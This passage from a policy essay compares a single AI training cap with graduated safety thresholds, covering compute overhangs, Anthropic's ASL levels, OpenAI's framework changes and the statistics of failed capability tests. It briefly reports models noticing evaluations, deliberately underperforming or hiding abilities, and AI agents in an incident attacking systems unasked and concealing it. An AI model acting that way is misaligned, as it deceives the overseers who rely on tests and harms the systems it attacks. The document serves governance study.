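| Cap on capability, with growth halved | None | 15-fold |

The total increase is 225-fold under either cap if growth is unchanged, and 15-fold if growth is halved. The designer can choose whether progress comes during the pause or after it, but can reduce the total only by slowing progress in chips and research.

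A cap on the size of training runs could miss many models in practice. According to Kaplan's article, quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would not have stopped those models.

backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches become dangerous sooner.

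In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10^26. At the rate Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s, the largest cluster their treaty would leave undeclared, that would take about 200 years. This is reassuring for now, but if the requirement fell six-fold a year, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over two and a half years, and the same cluster could then meet it in two years.

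A cap on capability avoids the leak only if the measure captures everything that matters. Log-perplexity, for example, doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which is one of Kaplan's objections to it.

### Safety evidence from weaker models

Anyone who lifts a cap because existing models look safe is assuming that the next ones will be similar. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

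The overhang makes the problem worse by widening the gap between the models researchers have studied and the first one after the pause. Anthropic's original policy called for new tests after every four-fold increase in effective compute. A 225-fold jump would cover nearly four of those intervals, and a 15-fold jump nearly two.

In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defender of conditional pauses thought that tests would be hard to beat, because a model would have to escape before its release or do badly on purpose, and even a human in its position would probably fail at both. That is a fair argument for starting a pause at a level well above the models of 2023. It is weaker as an argument for ending one, because the models that follow will be stronger. GPT-6 Astra noticed about half of its tests, which is part of what it would need to do to fail them deliberately.

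Researchers could use the pause to test how well evidence from weaker models applies to stronger ones. They could develop a method on older models, use it to predict how the strongest existing model behaves, and check the prediction. There are now several generations of models on which to repeat this test, and repeated success would be a good reason to trust the method slightly beyond the tested range. That would justify raising the cap by a limited amount, but not removing it, because developers could then go arbitrarily far beyond that range.

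### The next danger after the cap

Suppose developers promise to pause development until they can keep thieves from copying their models' weights. They succeed, and the cap is lifted. A year later, a model can do AI research without human help. The promise doesn't cover this danger, so somebody has to propose a new limit and persuade the companies or a legislature to accept it before the next model is ready. There may be little time to do this if the pause created an overhang.

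There may also be little support. Leicht argues that when people see few signs of progress, they lose interest in regulating AI and start to treat earlier warnings as false alarms, while companies press governments to remove restrictions. A successful pause could have the same effect, because if nothing terrible happened during it, many voters would conclude that there had never been any danger.

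Supporters of a single cap can reply that this is a fault in the lifting condition. If the condition covered every serious danger up to superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues intend, the world would need no further caps. This works in principle, but researchers would have to solve problems that may not appear until models are stronger, which is much of why the halt Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. A narrower condition would end the pause sooner but would not cover later dangers.

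### The pressure on one decision

If a judge wrongly lifts a single cap, no restriction remains, whereas a wrong approval in a series still leaves another threshold ahead. Companies and investors also have a much stronger interest in the decision to lift a single cap than in any one step of a series. Világgazdaság reports that in 2026 OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in, and that AI-related borrowing has passed $500 billion. Lenders and investors with this much at stake would not wait patiently for alignment researchers to finish.

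Competition makes the problem worse if companies decide for themselves. Rodriguez notes that every week a company holds back gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a company judging its own pause. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic probably delayed something, since its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

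An outside judge would help, but only with access to the evidence. METR's evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. If evaluators approved the end of a cap on these terms, the public would have to trust their judgment.

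The commercial pressure may be weaker than it looks, at least when every company has to stop. Training is expensive, and Mikhailov says AI companies could make more money by selling the models they already have. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay was also only six weeks, and investors might react differently to a pause of several years.

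A better reply is that a single decision is hard to make quietly. Journalists, scientists and opposition politicians would be watching, and Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A series of routine approvals might attract much less attention. A single cap therefore has some advantage if the public is the main check on the decision, but a disadvantage if companies and officials do the real arguing in private.

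### Where to put the line

Whoever sets a cap has to choose its position in advance, and OpenAI's record shows how little evidence they have for that choice. When GPT-4 was the best model, nobody could have known that abilities capable of transforming cybersecurity would appear once log-perplexity fell below 0.8.

The caps proposed early on now look too low. In 2023 Karnofsky thought it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce models capable of catastrophe. Developers have since gone far beyond that year's models without a catastrophe, so a cap at that level would have stopped a lot of harmless progress, although nobody could have been sure of that then.

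Other thresholds have turned out to be too high. Anthropic supported a Californian law, SB 53, and described 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation. According to IT之家, McCandlish now says that capable models can fall below this threshold, and that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on it. In that August 2026 incident, AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and hid what they had done. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

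Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for regulation that Anthropic once supported. A threshold for regulation does less than a cap, since a developer above it may continue if it follows certain rules. At a six-fold improvement each year, algorithms make up that hundredfold difference in about two and a half years, so even a well-chosen limit goes out of date quickly.

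The usual way to avoid setting the cap too high is to leave a margin and stop well before the danger seems likely. One participant in the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted this, but asked whether a proper margin would mean that the pause should already have begun. Another wanted regulators to keep testing the strongest models during a pause and lower the cap if better algorithms made them more dangerous. Both suggestions make it less likely that the cap is too high but more likely that it is too low. A low cap matters less if regulators can raise it a little at a time. If they can only keep it or remove it, developers face a longer wait, and the jump when the cap is removed is larger.

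### Karnofsky's pause

Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* describes an ideal pause that avoids most of these problems. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He nevertheless put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built very powerful AI soon and without changing course. He also saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for adequate protections to be in place.

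If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted governments to impose a global pause immediately. The pause would have covered making general AI more capable, building more of the hardware that large training runs need, and finding algorithms that would contribute significantly to capability. Much less progress would therefore have built up during it than under a cap on models alone.

He had not always held this view. By 2023 he thought that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and that the next ones might be dangerous. He also worried that if someone stole a model and spread it widely, others might later find ways to make it more dangerous without training a new one, and nobody could take it back.

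His pause would have ended only for a limited advance and then resumed, which turns the single cap into a series of caps. Safety evidence has to hold only for the next step, which ends at another limit. If the first cap is too low, governments can raise it without abandoning it. A developer with a 225-fold overhang would have to use it in stages, and people could study the results of each stage before allowing the next.

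Karnofsky's sequence is much stricter than the thresholds that Amodei and Christiano had in mind. Everyone starts out paused, and nobody may proceed until there is good evidence that the next step is safe. The judges would still face pressure at every step, but with less at stake each time.

He did not expect to get this pause, and feared that campaigning for it would produce a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but allow work on algorithms and chips to continue. When that ban ended, or when someone found a method it didn't cover, progress could be far faster than if there had been no pause, and the international race more intense. He thought a pause could also end because people accepted attractive but inadequate safeguards, or decided that its supporters were raising false alarms. And if the rules were easy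 to evade, the most careful developers might obey them while the least careful continued.

Even so, Karnofsky thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the risk. He thought this would hold even if the law did nothing about chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. A pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, seemed bad to him. He had little confidence in either judgement, but they suggest that he saw an overhang as a drawback to weigh against the political value of a pause, and that he cared at least as much about whether the pause would last.

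In the meantime he supported responsible scaling policies. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree that some test results would justify stopping, and they could make the conditions stricter later. He thought these policies alone would not be enough, and that governments should almost certainly end up imposing stricter rules than companies had chosen.

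## How graduated thresholds work, and the case for them

The responsible scaling policies that Karnofsky supported start from a danger rather than from a cap on the size of training. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the standard definition, in which a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

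Karnofsky worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser for somebody trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer guarding against this would go through six steps:

1. It names the dangerous capability. Karnofsky imagines a model coaching somebody who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model is dangerous if that person would then have a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
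2. It tests for the capability at set intervals. The ideal experiment would have volunteers make real weapons, so the developer uses stand-ins, such as biology questions or laboratory work with a microbe that can't spread between people.
3. It leaves a margin for error by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near.
4. It sets up safeguards that match the danger. In this case, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.
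5. If it lacks the safeguards, it stops. It neither releases the model nor keeps a copy, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.
6. It resumes when the safeguards are in place.

Most of the stand-ins are easier than the real task, which makes it somewhat less difficult to show that a model can't do something. A model that does badly on the biology questions would probably be a poor adviser to a weapon-maker. If a model does well, it may or may not be dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test.

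Christiano told Patel that if a company's protections have improved, it can announce that it is ready for a more capable model before it has one. It then raises its limit and never reaches the fifth step.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's version took effect on 19 September 2023. It addressed catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). The company borrowed the structure from the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous pathogens. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that year, Anthropic described each of its AI Safety Levels as a conditional commitment. If a model has certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful models until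 certain safeguards are in place.

| Level | What the model can do | Needed to train and store it | Needed to use or sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a language model from 2018 or a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to matter. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model in 2023, here | Protection against opportunistic thieves, and tests for ASL-3 | Rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, and ways to report faults |
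| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low-level ability to act on its own | Security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists and make theft expensive for a state, and tests for ASL-4 | Experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail. Software watches for misuse |
| ASL-4 | Undefined. Anthropic's guess was a model that is the main security threat in a field such as cyberattacks, or can survive and copy itself in the real world, or greatly speeds up a hostile AI programme | Undefined. The guess was security that makes theft prohibitively costly even for states | Undefined. The guess included positive evidence that the model won't undermine its developer's safety measures |

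The split between the last two columns allows a threshold to stop training. Somebody can steal a model that Anthropic has never released, so the company has to secure the weights before it trains a dangerous model. It only has to finish the other safeguards before anyone uses the model, including its own staff.

The comparison with biosafety fails at the highest levels. The most dangerous pathogens already exist, so biologists know what their strictest laboratories have to contain, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model. Anthropic called its approach "building the airplane while flying it". It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 from the start and promised to define ASL-4, with tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model, then ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model, and so on.

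The ASL-3 threshold has two parts, one for misuse and one for autonomy. For misuse, Anthropic compared the help a model gives with what people could already find through search engines and textbooks. It was still developing the biological tests with outside experts. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human specialist between two and eight hours. One task is to retrain a smaller language model to insult anybody who asks when its birthday is but otherwise behave normally. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, and it reaches the threshold if it passes half of the tasks. Anthropic accepted one success in ten because it reasoned that a developer could easily improve a model that sometimes succeeds until it usually does.

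The company also counted any ability that someone could bring out with extra training costing less than 1 per cent of the original training. A thief could almost certainly train a model to stop refusing harmful requests for less than that. Refusals therefore don't lower a model's level, although they count as a safeguard for releasing it.

### Tests, margins and what happens when a test fires

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, because engineers keep finding ways to get better results from a finished model. It planned to track effective compute using log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

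A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold margin, meaning that a test should trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a danger would appear. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the test, then grows almost fourfold in effective compute before triggering the next one. The danger would then appear at 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times the model's current effective compute. That remaining margin also has to cover any training that continues while the testers finish their work.

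If the security measures for the next level are ready, Anthropic turns them on and continues training. If they are not, it pauses and investigates. If it concludes that the test was too cautious, it writes a better one, changes the policy and resumes training. If the danger is close, it resumes only after defining the next level and meeting that level's security requirements. If the model has already crossed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and senior staff decide whether to delete them.

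These rules specify the measure, the limit and the lifting condition much more precisely than Amodei's recollection of "certain safety problems". But Anthropic still decides whether its own test was too cautious, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Christiano, who had advised on the policy, listed the lack of effective independent oversight among its weaknesses in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He nevertheless put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 per cent.

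Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during a pause, while staff worked on whatever safeguard was missing.

### The two-year example with tests

At the growth rate in the earlier two-year example, a developer that never has to pause quadruples its effective compute about every six months. If it ran its last test just before the two years began, it would test again at 4, 16 and 64 times its starting level and finish at 225 times, just short of a fourth test at 256. At half that growth rate, it would test once, at 4 times, and finish at 15, just short of a second test at 16.

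Now suppose a dangerous ability appears at 100 times the original effective compute. If a single cap ends and no rule follows it, a developer can train straight through to 225 times without testing for that ability. Under Anthropic's scheme, the test should come back positive from a sixth of 100, or about 17 times. The test at 16 times is slightly too early, but the test at 64 times is positive, and the developer stops when it would still need about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the dangerous ability. Getting to that point has also taken a year and a half, during which the developer could have released several weaker models for people to find faults in.

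Regulators could instead lift a single cap and require the same tests afterwards. That would be much better than nothing, but the tests would come close together. If the first training run after the pause takes 100 days at a steady rate, the three tests fall on days 2, 7 and 28. In the worst case, testers would have less than four days after the day 7 test, and two weeks after the day 28 test, before training used up the remaining margin. Karnofsky points out that laboratory studies with human volunteers take a lot of calendar time, so the developer would have to stop training and wait for them. Tests at fixed multiples of compute work better in a field that is growing steadily than in one that has just come out of a long pause.

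A developer that pauses at a threshold also builds up an overhang, though usually a smaller one. If algorithms and chips improved at the usual rate, a six-month wait for safeguards would create an overhang of a little under fourfold, or about one test interval, while a two-year wait would create the same 225-fold overhang as a single cap.

### The five lifting problems again

Graduated thresholds cover the dangers that come after the first one is dealt with. A developer that has secured its weights against terrorists can't carry on regardless, because it has promised to write the tests for the next level before it trains a model at the current one. This works only if the developer can write those tests in time, and in 2023 the upper levels were mostly guesswork.

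Graduated thresholds reduce the overhang, since developers stop only when a safeguard is missing and many pauses would be short. Developers can also rely on a test run within the last fourfold increase in effective compute, rather than inferring how a model will behave from one with 225 times less. However, most of the tests in the 2023 policy measure what a model can do, and even a recent measurement of ability is not evidence that the model will behave well. Anthropic expected to need evidence of good behavior at ASL-4.

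Once a company passes one threshold, commercial pressure shifts to passing the next. Each decision to proceed matters less than lifting a single cap would, but there are more of these decisions, and a company that has safely passed three thresholds may find it hard to explain to investors why it should stop at the fourth.

Graduated thresholds also make it easier to decide where to draw the line, because nobody has to guess in advance how much compute makes a model dangerous. Whoever sets the thresholds must still decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and make similar decisions about cyberattacks and about AI that does its own research. Mistakes are easier to correct than under a single cap because the policy provides for revisions, but the same provision lets a company loosen a threshold it finds inconvenient.

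### Agreeing now to a pause later

Hubinger called scaling policies "pauses done right" largely because companies and governments can act on a policy that states when to stop and when to resume. He also thought people would agree to such a policy more readily, because its strictest rules apply to models nobody has built, so a company gives up possible future profits instead of present ones. Somebody who doubts language models will ever be dangerous loses very little by agreeing, since on that view no test will ever trigger the restrictions. Karnofsky makes the same argument about people who disagree over timing. Those who expect danger soon can expect serious safeguards soon, and the rest can expect to pay only for some testing.

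In the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main defender of conditional pauses argued that a late pause would be better than an immediate one because researchers would have more powerful models to study. The evidence of danger would also be clearer, so governments would probably be willing to keep the pause in place longer. And people would have had experience with strong models, including kinds of misuse that are hard to predict in advance. The writer admitted that an immediate pause is easier to explain and harder for companies to game, and that a conditional one might start too late. To reduce that last risk, the writer proposed setting a low trigger. For example, a developer might have to pause once its model passed 10 of the 12 tasks that ARC Evals used to test whether an AI could copy itself and survive without human help.

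Christiano gave some support to waiting. He guessed in his interview with Patel that if developers slowed down for a year in 2023, they would later make up at least half of that time, perhaps two thirds, by picking up easy improvements faster. He also thought a year's slowdown would be more useful later, when people knew more about the problem. But he believed pausing in 2023 would have done some good on balance, unless chipmakers kept expanding production throughout.

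Waiting for the first test to trigger a pause means accepting whatever risk the world runs until then. Hubinger would have been very surprised if the next generation of models carried a substantial risk of extinction. One commenter shared that intuition but did not trust anybody's, including their own, enough to put the risk below 1 per cent for each tenfold rise in compute. The commenter pointed out that 1 per cent of everyone alive is 80 million people. The generations that followed caused no such catastrophe, but this does little to settle the disagreement, because that outcome was likely even if the risk was 1 per cent.

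Another commenter objected that tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and wanted strong evidence that there were no others. Karnofsky answers this kind of worry by arguing that the same safeguards help against many dangers. Good security for the weights would help against a threat nobody has imagined, because a thief who can't copy the model can't misuse it. It would do much less about a model that misbehaves inside the company. He also concedes that thresholds suit large, distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents, which people may have to notice and deal with as they happen.

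### How much risk thresholds could remove

Christiano thought that a very good scaling policy, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in the risk from AI. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous capability would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause.

One commenter called the figure wild and forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60 per cent to about 50. Christiano answered that he had been imagining international regulation, with a pause lasting many years if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. To illustrate how much safety rules might achieve, someone else said that the rate of fatal accidents at work is about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States. The first commenter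 then revised the estimate, but only to a reduction by a factor of about 1.25.

They differed mainly over whether several more years and a great deal more effort would solve the alignment problem. The tenfold figure is an estimate for thresholds that governments enforce worldwide. Christiano claimed less for a single company's policy, such as Anthropic's. He thought it reduced risk meaningfully by making protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready.

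He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk significantly further than thresholds would. But he considered such a pause unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and thought thresholds could get most of the benefit while appealing to more people. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a lot of risk. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible", and wondered whether "responsible scaling policies" was the right name.

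### From company policy to law

Christiano wrote that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation, because not every company would adopt one, outsiders would have too little oversight of those that did, and the public should demand more safety than developers are likely to choose. METR took the same position when it published its definition. Both saw the policies as a first step that companies could take on their own.

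Hubinger expected the policies to make regulation easier. He argued that governments know what to do when 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a standard and the rest is continuing without it. In 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which companies would experiment for a year or two before formal standards and outside audits became common. Governments could then write into law whatever had proved practical, perhaps as soon as 2026.

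Critics feared that this would let companies write their own rules. In a reply to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one critic argued that Anthropic had invented a new way of managing risk while ignoring more established ones, and that governments would make matters worse by adopting it. The critic also disputed the policy's assumption that scaling could continue as long as somebody managed the danger. A later commenter on Hubinger's post accepted his slogan for policies that international regulation enforces, but not for voluntary ones.

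Some regulation has since arrived. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It took the relevant parts from its existing safety framework, which is roughly how Hubinger and Karnofsky hoped company policies would feed into law. But OpenAI also wrote that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required, whereas Karnofsky had wanted the law to go beyond companies' own practices.

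### What crossing a threshold stops

The frameworks differ over whether a developer has to stop training, stop deployment (making the model available for use), or neither.

| Framework | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Stops until the next level's security is ready | Stops until the next level's deployment safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, High capability | Continues | Stops until safeguards are sufficient |
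| OpenAI, Critical capability | Needs sufficient safeguards to continue | Stops until safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | No automatic stop | No automatic stop |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Stops if nothing can keep the risk below the company's own threshold | The same |

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer commits the company to stopping on its own.

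The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the company the most freedom. As Karnofsky describes it, Google listed "Critical Capability Levels" and a range of possible safeguards, but would decide case by case which safeguards a given level needed. If a model reached a warning level too early, Google would pause development or deployment, or take extra precautions such as more precise tests. Crossing a threshold therefore stopped training or deployment only if the company chose to stop.

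Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. On paper this covers training as well as deployment, which is more than OpenAI promises for a model at its High level. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so it could comply without ever having to stop.

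OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a Critical one could open new routes. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Requirements also vary with the danger. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High ability to improve AI itself triggers only security controls, and that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level.

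In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level could, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets. OpenAI put part of the burden of proof where Aguirre wanted it by acting without having established that Astra could do this. It paused all activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

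Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the two-week pause in training had covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. A significant amount of other work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while researchers used smaller runs to gather evidence that the models were aligned. When training resumed, OpenAI expected monitoring to use additional computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the amount being monitored.

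This is the clearest case so far of a threshold slowing down a leading developer, but the threshold was not the only cause. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI halted some of its research immediately afterwards. Nobody can tell whether it would have halted as much research because of Astra's test results alone.

OpenAI then began rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and models were reaching levels that had only been imagined when it was written. The company was still working on new rules in late September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning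 run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, although OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. This rule would require a developer to justify each run before continuing it, even if no test result had crossed a threshold.

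## Whether the thresholds can be defined and measured in time

A series of thresholds improves on a single cap only if someone can define each threshold and detect that a model is approaching it. If the next threshold is still undefined when a developer passes the last one, the developer is as free as it would be after a single cap was lifted. If the tests miss a danger, the developer trains past a threshold without knowing it. Critics of Anthropic's first policy raised both possibilities within weeks of its publication, and we can now check them against a record of more than two years.

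### The blank levels

In 2023 Anthropic said its guesses about ASL-4 were so speculative that they would probably bear little resemblance to the final version. Some critics cared much more about ASL-4 than about ASL-3, because ASL-4 is roughly the level at which a model might escape human control, whereas the concern at ASL-3 is that a model might help a criminal. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 conversation, two people who follow AI safety closely discussed Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the questions that mattered most. One put the chance that Anthropic would produce tests and fairly specific safeguards for ASL-4 at about 60 per cent, assuming two years passed without a model reaching ASL-3. The other roughly agreed, and worried about the remaining 40 per cent, in which the policy would have quietened the company's critics without producing those tests and safeguards.

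One critic in the October 2023 forum debate said that under a good policy, a company would promise to run, say, five named tests for ten named capabilities, and would publish the score at which it would stop scaling and the score at which it would resume. Another critic wanted Anthropic to define the upper levels immediately, because a company that waits until it has almost reached a level will be tempted to pick the strictest definition that still allows it to continue, which may not be strict enough.

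Defenders answered that nobody knew how to write such promises. Tests for the upper levels written in 2023 would have been easy to pass for the wrong reasons, and Anthropic expected that any definitions it wrote that early would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". Nick Joseph, a co-founder who ran the first stage of the company's model training, made the same argument in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that nobody really knew how to test a superintelligent model, so Anthropic had started with the nearest risks and would define each level when it reached the one before.

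That is a good reason not to write detailed tests too early, but a developer can still commit not to pass a level it hasn't yet defined. One of the critics suggested deliberately over-cautious default rules, which a company could relax only with a compelling argument that outsiders had reviewed. A supporter of scaling policies similarly proposed that a developer that doesn't know which safeguards would be enough should name an earlier point that it can handle, and stop there until it has published a new policy and given the public a chance to examine it. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model came close to this, but set aside no time for public scrutiny.

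### When the developer writes the standard later

A promise to pause until a standard is met restrains a developer only if the standard is hard to meet, and Anthropic was going to write the ASL-4 standard itself. One critic imagined that the company could simply publish a post that defined ASL-4, named an updated version of its existing training method as the way to align such models, and promised better security. Anthropic would then have kept its word, because it had not committed to providing any particular evidence that going further was safe.

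The security requirements for ASL-3 were much more concrete, but critics expected Anthropic to work through the checklist and carry on. One of them became somewhat less sure after seeing a prediction market that gave a 35 per cent chance that the security commitments would make Anthropic pause for at least a month.

Defenders replied that this was the purpose, because the chance to avoid a pause gives a company a strong reason to start early. Joseph said the policy had put Anthropic's safety teams under the same pressure as its product teams, because a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards can't earn money until they work. He also liked that the company had to succeed to satisfy the policy, and not just spend a certain amount or try hard. This is persuasive for ASL-3, where the teams had something definite to achieve. If a level's requirements are still unwritten, the same pressure could just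 as easily lead the company to write easier ones.

In the 2023 conversation, the more sceptical participant suggested that the most important parts of scaling policies tend to be vague because a policy both describes what a company expects to do and binds the company to doing it. If a company can't easily take a promise back, it will avoid making definite promises about expensive decisions that are still years away. The sceptic would have preferred a list of the conditions under which each company would stop and resume, which outsiders could criticise, and proposed calling it a "conditional pause commitment". The other participant liked the name but pointed out that it leaves out the safeguards, even though the need for a pause depends on them.

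### What policymakers might have thought

Critics also feared that governments would overestimate the policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's own policy. A minister who read this could easily have missed that nobody had yet decided which safeguards a model above ASL-3 would need. One critic would have thought better of the policies if their authors had said openly that the field was immature, that voluntary commitments were clearly insufficient, and that they would much prefer governments to step in. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, raised a related objection, that people might feel a problem had been dealt with when companies had dealt with only part of it.

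Hubinger answered that he had meant to describe how the policies could succeed, that he had also listed ways they could fail, and that he wanted more public pressure on companies to improve the policies. This is a fair defence of his essay, but it doesn't settle what a busy official would conclude from it.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares Anthropic's policy with the British government's guidance. The institute noted that Anthropic had done best of the companies on this subject and called its policy a commendable first step. But one of its top recommendations was that Anthropic and its competitors define verifiable risk thresholds, which critics considered essential and Anthropic's policy still lacked.

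### Why a failed test proves so little

Once a company has defined a threshold, it has to test whether a model has crossed it. A model's failure on such a test is harder to interpret than a pass. In the December 2024 conversation, one of Anthropic's co-founders said that the company puts a great deal of research into this because there may always be "some trick that we haven't thought of" that would let a model do something very dangerous.

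Under the 2023 policy, a model passed an autonomy task if it succeeded once in ten attempts. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a model with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. Even a 1 per cent rate could be dangerous, because somebody who makes 100 attempts and can recognise a good result would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

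These figures apply to only one way of using the model, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may appear to lack abilities it has. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that nobody could determine the true upper limit of what a generative model can do. It also warned that an ASL-4 model with bad aims might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some kinds of tests.

A year later Anthropic reported several shortcomings in its own testing. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one field the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the promised sixfold margin, because they had no way to estimate it with confidence. They had also finished one round three days late. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal, which is plausible for the models of 2024, but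 leaving out those techniques makes a model look weaker than it is.

Testers partly get round this with easier stand-in tasks. Joseph called the dangerous capabilities red lines and the tests yellow lines, which a model should cross first. For Claude 3, Anthropic used multiple-choice questions about biology and compared how well people did relevant tasks using Claude versus a search engine. To look for early signs of autonomy, it gave the model tasks such as adding a security flaw to a popular open-source program, stealing an access key for an AI service, and writing a worm that spreads to undefended computers. These tasks help only while models fail them. Once a model passes, testers can't tell from the result how close it is to the red line.

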